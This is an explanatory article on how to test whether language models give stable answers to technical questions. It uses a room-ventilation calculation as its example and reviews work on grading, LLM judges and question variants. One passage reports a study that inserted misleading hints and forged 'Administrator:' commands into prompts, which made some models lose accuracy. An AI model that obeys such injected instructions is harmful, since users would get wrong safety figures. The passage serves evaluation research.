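# Testing whether language models give stable answers to technical questions

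## What it means for a technical answer to be stable

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. People ask these programs technical questions, such as how long a laboratory technician should air a room after a spill or how much of a drug a nurse should draw up. A model sometimes gives a different number when the same question is repeated or reworded. *Stability* is the degree to which a model's answer stays the same, in the respects that matter, when someone repeats the question or changes it in ways that should not affect the answer. An evaluator tests stability by sending a model many copies and versions of one question and comparing the replies. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the input, made to see whether the answer changes.

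### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The longer text becomes the input for the next step, so a token drawn early shapes everything after it. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. As Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

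p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the higher-scoring token wins 73% of the draws. At 0.5 it wins 88%, and at 2 only 62%. At a setting of zero the software skips the draw and always takes the top token, a method known as greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding should give one answer per prompt, but it often does not. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and when two tokens almost tie, that difference decides which one leads. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* In one run, a model put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The order of the additions depends mainly on how busy the server is, according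 to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by the AI company Thinking Machines. A busy server processes more requests together, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The company sent an open model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but others can change whether an answer is correct. When Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, though only about one point on a larger set of mathematics problems.

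An evaluator cannot always choose the temperature. According to the October 7 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's model for fast, high-volume work. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error from a model that accepts only the default value of 1. With models like these, the evaluator has to accept the variation and ask each question more than once.

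### A question with one answer

An industrial hygienist might face the following problem. A well-mixed room of 60 cubic metres contains a vapour at 2,000 parts per million (ppm). A fan supplies 10 cubic metres of clean air a minute. How long will the concentration take to fall to 25 ppm?

"Well-mixed" means that the concentration is the same everywhere in the room, so the air that leaves carries vapour at the room's current concentration, C. As much air leaves as the fan brings in. If V is the volume of the room and Q the airflow, the room holds V × C of vapour and loses Q × C of it a minute:

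V dC/dt = −QC, which gives C(t) = C₀ exp(−Qt/V).

Here C₀ is the concentration at the start. Solving for the time,

t = (V/Q) ln(C₀/C) = (60/10) × ln(2,000/25) = 6 × ln 80 ≈ 26.3 minutes.

The fan moves a roomful of air in six minutes, but the clean air mixes with the contaminated air instead of pushing it out. The concentration therefore falls only by a factor of about 2.7 every six minutes, and 736 ppm remain after the first six.

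### Accuracy, two kinds of stability, and reliability

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Sampling stability* is agreement among answers to an identical prompt asked several times. *Perturbation stability* is agreement among answers to different versions of a question that should have the same answer. A model can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as some invented replies to the ventilation question show. In the right-hand version, the evaluator has only converted the volume and the airflow to litres.

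| Pattern | Original wording, four runs (minutes) | Litres, four runs (minutes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 26.3, 26.3, 26.3, 26.3 | 26.3, 26.3, 26.3, 26.3 | 100% |
| Wrong and stable | 11.4, 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | 11.4, 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | 0% |
| Stable when repeated, unstable when reworded | 26.3, 26.3, 26.3, 26.3 | 11.4, 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | 50% |
| Unstable when repeated | 18.0, 34.6, 18.0, 34.6 | 34.6, 18.0, 34.6, 18.0 | 0% |

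The figure of 11.4 minutes comes from an ordinary mistake, using a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs the natural one. A model that made this mistake every time would be perfectly stable in both senses, but anyone who trusted its answer would be exposed to about 298 ppm, twelve times the target. Only a comparison with the correct answer would reveal the error, however often the question was repeated or reworded.

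Real models show a milder version of this. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's labels varied across 30 phrasings of an instruction, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 1 (labels spread evenly over every category). Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.043 when it sorted scientific papers into seven fields and 0.127 when it sorted questions by what they were about. Its F1 score, here close to the share of correct labels, was 0.627 for the papers and 0.848 for the questions, so it was steadier on the task it did worse on. The measure is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, but for the same reason it can miss a mistake that never varies.

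The replies in the bottom row of the table have the opposite problem, because they are correct on average but vary too much. The mean of 18.0 and 34.6 minutes is 26.3, which is correct to one decimal place, but a technician would act on one reply, not on the mean of eight. A technician who gets the 18-minute reply would go in at about 100 ppm.

Averages over many questions also hide this instability. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models, including GPT-3.5, which was already old. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% correctly in the original wording. When the researchers took the most common grade across all wordings of each question, the figure was 52.7%. Yet for 16.5% of the questions, the original wording earned a different grade from the majority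 of wordings, and for 31%, the wordings of a single question earned at least two different grades. The average barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A stable average is therefore reassuring to someone comparing models on a leaderboard, but not to someone who has a single question.

*Reliability* is the probability of operating without failure over a stated number of uses under stated conditions. No row of the table is enough to establish it. Eight replies to one question provide little evidence of reliability, even if all eight are right.

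### Test and retest

The distinction between the two kinds of stability comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes in people. A psychologist who wants to know whether a questionnaire gives consistent results can hand it to the same people twice, and the agreement between the two sittings is its *test-retest reliability*. Or the psychologist can write two versions that should measure the same thing, and the agreement between the versions is their *parallel-forms reliability*. (The word "reliability" in these phrases means consistency of measurement, a much weaker property than failure-free operation.)

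Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities measured both sampling stability and perturbation stability in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study of how language models choose between gambles. Each model chose between a sure number of play-money units and an even chance of 20 units or nothing. The sure amount ran from 5 to 15, and each model faced each of the eleven choices 50 times. From these choices, the researchers estimated the sure amount at which the model was indifferent between the two options. They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of that estimate. For perturbation stability, they changed details that should not matter and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. They changed the order of the options and the format of the reply, rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its information (an even chance became "5 in 10 times"),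 and tried 31 added sentences, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. For both measures, a higher number means a less stable model.

The test-retest half of the analogy arguably suits models better than people, because a person may remember the first sitting, while a model in a fresh conversation starts from the prompt alone. But a choice about a gamble has no correct answer. Cautious and bold choices can both be sensible, so the study could measure whether a model's preference was stable but not whether it was right. A ventilation time can be right or wrong, so a test of it has to record both correctness and stability.

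### Why technical questions suit the test, and why they are hard

Technical questions often have one answer that anyone can check. In the work of Faghih and colleagues, mathematical answers needed only a rule that treats 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number, while factual answers needed a grading scheme with separate labels for correct, incorrect and not attempted. Summaries would be harder still to check, since two good ones may have almost no sentences in common. An evaluator who has a formula also knows how the answer should change when the question changes in substance. If the target rises to 50 ppm, the room takes 6 × ln 40, or 22.1 minutes, so a model that still returns 26.3 is repeating its earlier answer.

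Small differences can also cause errors in these questions, most obviously differences in units. A fan's label may give cubic feet per minute, and an exposure limit may be in milligrams per cubic metre, which can't be converted to ppm without the vapour's molar mass. Switching units adds a step of arithmetic, so the reworded question is harder than the original even though it means the same and has the same answer.

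Small differences also matter when an answer has to meet a threshold. Rounding 26.3 minutes down to 26 leaves the room at 26.2 ppm, just above the target, while rounding up to 27 brings it down to 22.2 ppm. A one-minute difference that looks like noise can therefore determine whether the room meets the target.

The correct answer also depends on the question's assumptions. The calculation assumes that nothing is still giving off vapour. If a leak adds just one litre of vapour a minute, the concentration settles near 100 ppm and never reaches 25, however long the fan runs. If the words "well-mixed" are removed from the question, a careful engineer might allow for dead corners by treating the fan as, say, a third as effective, and get 79 minutes. A model that did the same would be giving a sensible answer to a different question, so counting the change as instability would be a fault in the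 test.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attacks

Stability here concerns the variation that ordinary users produce without thinking about it, such as a typing error, different units, or a paragraph of an email pasted above the question. Inputs crafted to make a model fail are a separate problem with its own methods. An attacker searches for a single input that works, while an evaluator of stability wants to know how often the wordings that real people use change the answer. Faghih and colleagues contrast their paraphrases with perturbations built to cause failure, and Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, test only formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose.

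This approach predates chatbots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed it from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output can still check whether two outputs relate as they should. Their *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the output and counts how often the output changes. When they swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial tool for detecting positive or negative sentiment failed 20.8% of the time. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues applied the idea to the layout of prompts for language models, changing only details such as colons, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released that year, differed by 76 percentage points between its best and worst formats. That figure is widely quoted, but it is the extreme. Across 53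 tasks and several models, with ten random formats each, the median gap was 7.5 points. Even when all the formats are harmless, the gap between best and worst is closer to what an attacker would want to know than to what a user would experience, because it doesn't measure how often users would hit the bad format.

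## Deciding which changes in an answer matter

Two replies to the ventilation question will rarely match word for word, and most of the differences are harmless. Before counting changes, a tester has to decide when to treat two answers as the same. Testers use four main criteria, ranging from identical text (the strictest) to the same decision (the loosest).

### From identical text to the same decision

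A computer can easily check whether two answers have *identical text*. This check suits a test of whether a system reproduces its output exactly, like the one Thinking Machines ran with its Feynman prompt. It is too strict for technical answers because it treats "26.3 minutes" and "26.3 min" as different, so a model that only varies its phrasing looks as bad as one that varies its answer.

Comparing answers by *same meaning* allows for paraphrases and changes of unit, so "26.3 minutes" agrees with "0.44 hours" (26.4 minutes). But it treats all differences in meaning alike. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on 490 questions, each in ten paraphrases, with GPT-4 labelling pairs of answers as the same or contradictory. With only these two labels, 40 minutes and 12 minutes would contradict 26.3 minutes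 equally, although a technician who followed the first answer would wait longer than necessary and one who followed the second would walk into the vapour.

*Same number within a tolerance* suits calculations. With a tolerance of one minute, 26.3 and 26.4 agree, but 12 doesn't agree with either. This comparison doesn't show the direction of an error or cover anything in the reply except the number. If a tester sorts replies into groups of matching answers, the groups can also depend on where the sorting starts, because 25.5 agrees with 26.3 and 26.3 agrees with 27.1, but 25.5 and 27.1 disagree. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing every reply with the calculated answer.

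Two answers are *decision-equivalent* if they would lead a competent user to the same action. This criterion allows differences in wording and digits, but it can separate answers that give the same number. Suppose one reply gives 26.3 minutes and warns that the figure holds only if the air is well mixed, while another gives the same figure without the warning. A technician who reads the warning may take a gas reading in the far corner before going in. If the fan is only a third as effective there, the corner is still at about 464 ppm after 26.3 minutes.

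Testing for decision-equivalence takes the most work because the tester has to specify who the user is and what that user would do. A technician who always takes a reading before entering would be safe after any of these replies, so a tester who assumed such a user would find hardly any changes that mattered.

### Grading changes by their consequences

Labeling answers only "same" or "different" is also often too coarse for decisions. If the correct airing time is 26.3 minutes, an answer of 40 minutes brings the room down to 2.5 ppm, which is safe but wastes 14 minutes. An answer of 12 minutes leaves the room at 271 ppm, about eleven times the target. It helps to grade changes by what would happen to someone who acted on the new answer, as safety standards grade equipment failures by severity. The table compares several possible replies with a correct first reply, "26.3 minutes, provided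 that the air is well mixed and the spill has been cleaned up."

| Second reply | What happens if a technician acts on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 hours, with the same conditions | The wait changes by a few seconds | No change |
| 40 minutes, with the same conditions | The room is safe, but the technician loses 14 minutes | Minor |
| "I can't help with that" | The technician has no guidance and may wait, guess or ask someone else | Abstention, counted separately |
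| 26.3 minutes, with no mention of mixing | The room is safe if the air is well mixed, but a poorly ventilated corner may hold hundreds of ppm | Serious |
| 26.3 minutes, "even while the liquid is still evaporating" | The room is safe if the spill is gone, but a source of one litre of vapour a minute holds it near 100 ppm | Serious |
| 12 minutes | The technician enters at 271 ppm | Critical |

In the fifth row, both replies give the right number, but their reasons contradict each other. One says the number holds only if the spill has been cleaned up, and the other says cleanup doesn't matter. A tester who reads only the final number will miss the contradiction, which is harmless until someone applies the advice to a room where liquid remains on the floor.

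These grades apply only to this question and this user. A longer airing time is the cautious answer for a technician who wants to go back to work, but when a nurse asks about a dose, there may be no cautious direction to err in, because too little of a drug can harm a patient just as too much can.

Refusals need their own count. Marking them as wrong makes a model that sometimes declines look as dangerous as one that sometimes gives a wrong answer, while dropping them means judging the model only on the questions it answered. Replies that the grading software cannot read also need a separate count. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' output, counted refusals and unreadable replies separately. On one task, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and gave malformed output another 22.4% of the time. A single failure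 rate would not have distinguished the model's unwillingness to answer from its formatting errors.

### Setting a tolerance from the safety margin

A tolerance should come from the harm that an error could do. In the ventilation question, someone who airs the room for δ minutes too few finds the concentration higher than the target by a factor of exp(Qδ/V). If the target is C and the concentration must never exceed a limit L, the largest shortfall that keeps the room within the limit is

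δ = (V/Q) ln(L/C).

If the hygienist chose 25 ppm because it is half of a 50 ppm limit, then δ = 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 minutes, and any answer above 22.1 minutes keeps the room under the limit. If 25 ppm is itself the limit, δ is zero, so no shortfall is acceptable.

The tester should not let the model's error use up the whole margin, though. The hygienist included it to cover problems such as uneven mixing, a badly calibrated meter or a worn fan. If the fan delivers only 90% of its rated airflow, a technician who enters after 22.1 minutes is exposed to 72 ppm, well over the limit. A tester might instead let the model's error raise the concentration by a tenth, to 27.5 ppm. That allows a shortfall of 6 × ln 1.1 minutes, or about 34 seconds, so answers of 25.7 minutes or more pass.

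How much too long an answer can be depends on how much harm the extra wait does. The limit might be an hour in a storeroom and five minutes in an operating theatre. The acceptable range therefore usually extends further on one side of the correct answer than the other, so the customary "within 5%" describes it poorly. In this example, an answer that is 5% too short is off by 1.3 minutes and leaves the room 24% above the target.

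### Answers near a threshold

Some questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose the fan has run for 27 minutes and the technician asks whether the room is below 25 ppm. The true figure is 22.2 ppm. A model that calculates 22 ppm in one run and 26 in the next will answer "yes" and then "no", although its two estimates are close. After only 10 minutes, the true figure is 378 ppm. A model that calculates 378 in one run and 700 in the next will answer "no" both times, although the second estimate is badly wrong.

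The number of answer flips therefore depends on how many questions lie close to the threshold, as well as on the model. A flip rate measured on a set full of borderline rooms is a poor guide to the rate for rooms in general. A tester can record the number behind each yes or no and report the close cases separately.

Close cases also need a different answer key. If a gas meter is accurate to within 10%, the true level could be 26 ppm when the meter reads 24. The best advice is then to run the fan for a few more minutes and measure again, so a tester should accept that reply and reserve the serious grade for an unjustified "yes". If 25 ppm is a hard limit, the tester also has to check the limit before applying the tolerance, because an answer of 26 minutes is within 34 seconds of the correct time but misses the target.

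### Five kinds of grader

Once the criterion is settled, a person or program must apply it to perhaps thousands of replies. The simplest grader is a program that looks for the answer in an expected place and compares it with a key. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. For example, one common rule for grading questions about stories counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks against a key of "50 years". A more careful program can read the number and unit, convert to minutes and check whether the result is in the acceptable range. For a question like the ventilation one, this is often the best grader available, if it can distinguish the final answer from the other numbers in the reply.

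With multiple-choice questions, testers can skip the written reply and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, usually by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. This takes little compute, but it can measure something that no user would see. For example, if the prompt tells the model to begin with "I have chosen option", the most likely first token is "I". A program that compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point is ranking four tokens that the model was unlikely to write there.

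An entailment model is a smaller program that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. A tester can call two answers the same if each follows from the other. An answer with a warning about mixing implies the same answer without it, but not the reverse, so this two-way check should catch a lost warning. It would also flag a harmless extra remark. Because the program does no arithmetic, it may fail to match 0.44 hours with 26.4 minutes.

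A general language model can also act as the grader, or *judge*. The tester gives it the question, the correct answer and the reply, and it decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. It handles unusual phrasing and units, but it may accept wrong answers, and its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions.

Only people who know the field can judge whether a missing warning would change what a technician does. Their work is slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that labeling the feedback five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs took 200 hours of work.

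### Is the instability in the model or in the grading?

The dispute about how unstable models are centres on the choice of grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid grading. Models wrote correct answers in different forms, and the grading software marked some of them wrong.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks. Four were small open models (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families) and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o rewrote the instructions into 12 templates that varied the phrasing, the option labels and the requested answer format, and the models answered with greedy decoding. The researchers graded the replies in two ways. The rigid method used option probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and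 matching rules for two of the three open-ended sets. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the replies with access to the correct answer.

The grading method made a large difference for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid grading ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For Llama-2, an older model, it fell from 14 points to about two, so the steadiness of newer models does not fully explain the effect.

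Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and near 0 when they are unrelated. In each row of the table, the first two figures cover the same set of models. The last column comes from a separate check, in which three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

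| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid grading | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories and scripts) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
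| SimpleQA (short facts) | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first two columns support the argument well, but on GPQA Diamond, the hardest science set, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal between wordings under the judge. The correlation is 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because strong models stay ahead of weak ones under almost any wording. On MATH, the rigid method gave rankings as steady as the judge's because it simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them, which avoided the errors caused by cruder rules.

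The last column is harder to reconcile with the paper's thesis, although Hua and colleagues read it as evidence that wording has little effect. The students judged meaning, not format, and across all six sets their verdict was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average was almost constant, yet 7 of its 50 sampled questions changed grade at least once. Faghih and colleagues also found flips despite a steady average, using graders that likewise disregarded how answers were worded.

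Some of the 27% may have causes other than rewording. On MATH, each template also came with different worked examples. On GPQA Diamond, the students graded only Gemma-2, which may have been guessing at graduate-level questions. Neither explanation applies to the 14% on ARC-Challenge. *ReliableEval* (2025) also reports substantial sensitivity to wording in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both stronger than most of the models Hua and colleagues tested.

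*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 900 questions about science, arithmetic and general academic subjects, with one irrelevant word added to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or rude, with three levels of rudeness. The models had to answer in a single token. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unaltered questions (five kinds of word for each of seven models). A random word lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 45.9%. Refusals stayed below 2.2% for every model and question set, so they could not explain drops of that size.

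When the same models could answer freely, only 4 of the 35 comparisons were significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy now fell from 79.4% to 77.7%. The result suggests that single-token tests exaggerate the instability that chatbot users would meet. It is consistent with Hua and colleagues, but it does not show that grading was to blame, because free-form answers change two things at once. The grader has a full reply to read, and the model can work through the problem before answering. The comparisons also use average accuracy, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out here too.

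### How a lenient judge hides differences

A judge can err in the other direction and make an unstable model look stable. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on students' Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

The effect on a stability test follows from a short calculation. Let g be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge then reports a success rate of

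P = g × a + (1 − g) × b.

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction b of incorrect ones. If two wordings have true success rates g₁ and g₂, the difference between their reported rates is (g₁ − g₂)(a − b). With a = 0.96 and b = 0.75, the reported difference is 0.21 times the true one. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in the original wording and 70% after a change of units, the judge would accept 93.9% and 89.7% of its answers, so a fall of 20 points would look like a fall of about four.

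Leniency on this scale probably does not explain the results of Hua and colleagues. Their judge had the correct answer to compare with, while the judges in the feedback study had to work out whether a comment was valid. Hua's judge also agreed closely with the students, with a kappa of 0.92 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). On the questions about stories, where answers vary more, kappa was only 0.67.

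Their judge had a different weakness. Its standard instructions included "Ignore any explanation in the prediction", which is sensible for a multiple-choice test. But if the key held only the number and the judge did not strictly check the direction of an error, the same instructions would give full marks to the second, fourth and fifth rows of a table like the one on ventilation. At the least, a judge that follows them cannot detect a lost warning.

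### Auditing a judge against experts

Before relying on a judge, a tester should have experts grade some of the same replies without seeing the judge's verdict or which version of the question produced each reply. The sample needs plenty of wrong answers. In the feedback study, about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. A random sample of 200 comments would have contained about 15 invalid ones, too few to estimate reliably how often the judge misses them. The tester would do well to add replies that are likely to be wrong, some near the threshold, and some with a warning removed.

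The tester can then estimate a and b separately and, if they are good enough, correct the reported rate:

g = (P − b) / (a − b).

With a − b = 0.21, the correction makes any error in P almost five times larger, so measuring a bad judge's error rates does not make it a reliable judge. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together from human labels on five models' feedback. Its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. A simpler method, which rejected any comment that at least four of the 14 judges rejected, had a largest error of 2.8 points.

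Both the formula and the elaborate version assume that a judge is equally lenient with all replies, but this assumption can fail in a stability test. If the judge misses more errors when replies are in litres, it will hide a real effect of the change of units, and if it wrongly rejects more correct replies in litres, it will create a false one. The audit should therefore estimate a and b separately for each kind of variant. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a statistical method that can let the two rates differ between groups of outputs.

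The judge's own stability also needs testing. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each of 880 items to 25 judges, using two wordings of the instruction and repeating each wording once. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with a request for a yes or no. The repeats measured how much the verdicts varied when the wording stayed the same. Beyond that variation, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual statements and by 18.1 points when the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. These judges had no answer key, so a judge that only compares a reply with a known answer may do better. The larger drop for coherence ratings is still a reason to ask judges narrow questions, such as "Does the reply tell the user to check that the air is mixed?", instead of asking for a mark out of five. Combining the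 verdicts from several wordings also helps, according to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

Experts disagree with one another, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. The Alt-test checks whether the judge agrees with a group of experts about as well as one of their colleagues does. It leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well that expert and the judge each agree with the rest. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, applied the test to several judges. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this comparison with every expert, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed it with two-thirds of them. These results cover only law, so the tester would have to repeat the test with hygienists before relying on a judge for questions about ventilation.

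### Questions with more than one right answer

All these methods assume that the question has one correct answer. Suppose someone asks, "How long should I air a 60 cubic metre room after a solvent spill, with a fan that moves 10 cubic metres a minute?" The question leaves out the starting concentration, the target concentration and how well the air mixes. Depending on what a model assumes about these, 26.3, 22.1 and 79 minutes can each be right. A difference between them is therefore not an answer flip.

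Such gaps may account for part of the instability that tests report. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida et al., 2025) found that ambiguous items were a common factor in advanced models' sensitivity to prompts. An easy precaution is to have two experts answer each question independently before the test. If they reach different numbers, the tester can add the missing facts or move the question to a separate set.

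In that separate set, the best reply usually asks for the missing facts, and the next best states its assumptions beside the number. The tester can check first whether the model asked or stated its assumptions, and then whether any number it gave follows from them. Answers of 22.1 minutes and 79 minutes can both pass if they follow from stated assumptions, while "26.3 minutes" with no stated assumptions fails, even though it would be correct for the full question. When a model asks, the tester can supply the missing facts from a script and grade the final answer as usual.

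If a model's reply is a question about the target in one run and only a number in the next, the difference matters, because only the first user learns that the answer depends on the target. But if the question is about an airflow the user has already given, the tester should count the reply as an abstention, because it helps the user no more than a refusal would.

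## Writing question variants that test stability

A technician dealing with a spill is unlikely to write the ventilation question in the tidy form used so far. A real message might read "solvent spill in store room, approx 60 m3, fan does 10 m3/min, meter says 2000 ppm, when are we under 25". Messages like this are the best source of question variants for a stability test, because textbook questions can miss how people actually write. A tester can take them from the logs of the system under test, or of a similar one, after removing names and other personal details.

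For each message, the tester adds any missing facts that the answer depends on (here, that the air is well mixed and that someone has cleaned up the liquid) and asks an expert to work out the answer. This completed question is the *seed*. It helps to list the details that rewording must not change, which here are the four quantities with their units, the word "well-mixed" and the fact that the fan brings in clean air. From each seed the tester writes *meaning-preserving variants*, which have the same correct answer, and *control variants*, which have a different one.

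### Changes that should not affect the answer

The table lists nine kinds of change that cover most of the ways ordinary users alter a question. The last column shows how a careless version of each change can spoil the test.

| Change | The ventilation question after the change | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The seed again, in a new conversation | The tester repeats it in the same conversation, where the model has its first answer to copy |
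| Typing errors | "A fan suplies 10 cubic metres of claen air a minute" | "25 ppm" becomes "25 ppb", and the correct answer becomes 67.7 minutes |
| Formatting and option order | The facts as a bulleted list, or "26.3 minutes" moved from option C to option A | One of the options is "both of the above" |
| Paraphrase | "How many minutes of ventilation will bring the vapour down to 25 ppm?" | "Clean air" becomes "air" |
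| Unit conversion | 60,000 litres, and 10,000 litres a minute | The tester rounds to 2,000 cubic feet and 350 a minute, which shortens the answer to 25.0 minutes |
| Reordered facts | The question first, then the fan, then the room | A word such as "it" or "then" now refers to the wrong thing |
| Irrelevant context | "The room is on the second floor" | "The room was painted yesterday", since fresh paint can give off vapour |
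| Tone or stated role | "I'm the site safety officer and I need this quickly" | The grader expects the same warnings for a safety officer as for a student |
| Language | The question in German | The translator leaves "2,000" as it is, which a German reader takes to mean two |

Typing errors and added text also come in different amounts. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) presented *Brittlebench*, a test suite from Meta that applies such changes to existing benchmarks. They found that two large open models generally lost more accuracy as typing errors increased. By default, the suite gives each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than most people's. A tester who wants to know what ordinary users will experience should match the error rate in the logs and treat higher rates as a stress test.

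Another way to handle the amount of change is to grade it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) sorted most kinds of change into five levels by how much of the text had actually changed, whatever the generator had been told to do. The measure was 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the two versions and T is their combined length. This works well for typing errors, but it doesn't measure how much a change matters. For example, replacing 10 with 5 in the ventilation question alters less than 1% of the text but doubles the correct answer.

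The first variants should each make only one change, so the tester can tell which change caused an answer to flip. Real messages combine several changes, so a later batch should too. When Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the order of the changes affected the result.

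Users sometimes add a wrong hint, such as "my colleague says to use a base-10 logarithm". The facts are the same, so the answer should still be 26.3 minutes. Golsefid tested this on 100 school arithmetic problems, with additions that ranged from mild suggestions ("perhaps") to forged commands beginning "Administrator:". All four models in the study lost more than a fifth of their normal accuracy at some level. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only at the highest level, which looks more like an attack than like anything a technician would write. Neither lost that much at any level of paraphrase, typing errors, formatting or irrelevant text. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, lost that much as soon as the added text hinted at a wrong operation, and also at the lowest level of irrelevant context. For a test of ordinary use, GPT-4o-mini's failures are more worrying, even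 though a summary could truthfully report that every model failed under conflicting instructions.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Faghih and colleagues used a three-stage procedure that other testers can copy. In the first stage, they had GPT-4.1-mini write several versions of each question. They instructed it to keep the meaning and gave it one cue, either structural (reorder the clauses, or use safe synonyms) or a tone such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

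The second stage removed versions that were too close to the original. A program divided the number of words each version shared with the original by the length of the shorter of the two, and kept only versions that scored below 0.8. This filter suits paraphrases but not every kind of variant. For example, it would remove the ventilation question in litres, which scores about 0.89.

The third stage checked the meaning in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini judged, yes or no, whether the two versions were the same question with the same assumptions. An entailment model then estimated whether each version followed from the other, with a threshold of 0.75 in both directions. A version had to pass both checks.

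Five people judged about 1,250 of the resulting pairs. They agreed with the procedure on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% of those from SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions. Agreement was lower on the mathematics problems, which are closer to technical questions, at 94.6% for competition mathematics and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

An agreement of 92.4% sounds high, but each GSM8K question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the other 7.6% were faulty and the faults fell at random, the chance that a question had at least one faulty paraphrase would be

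1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 49%.

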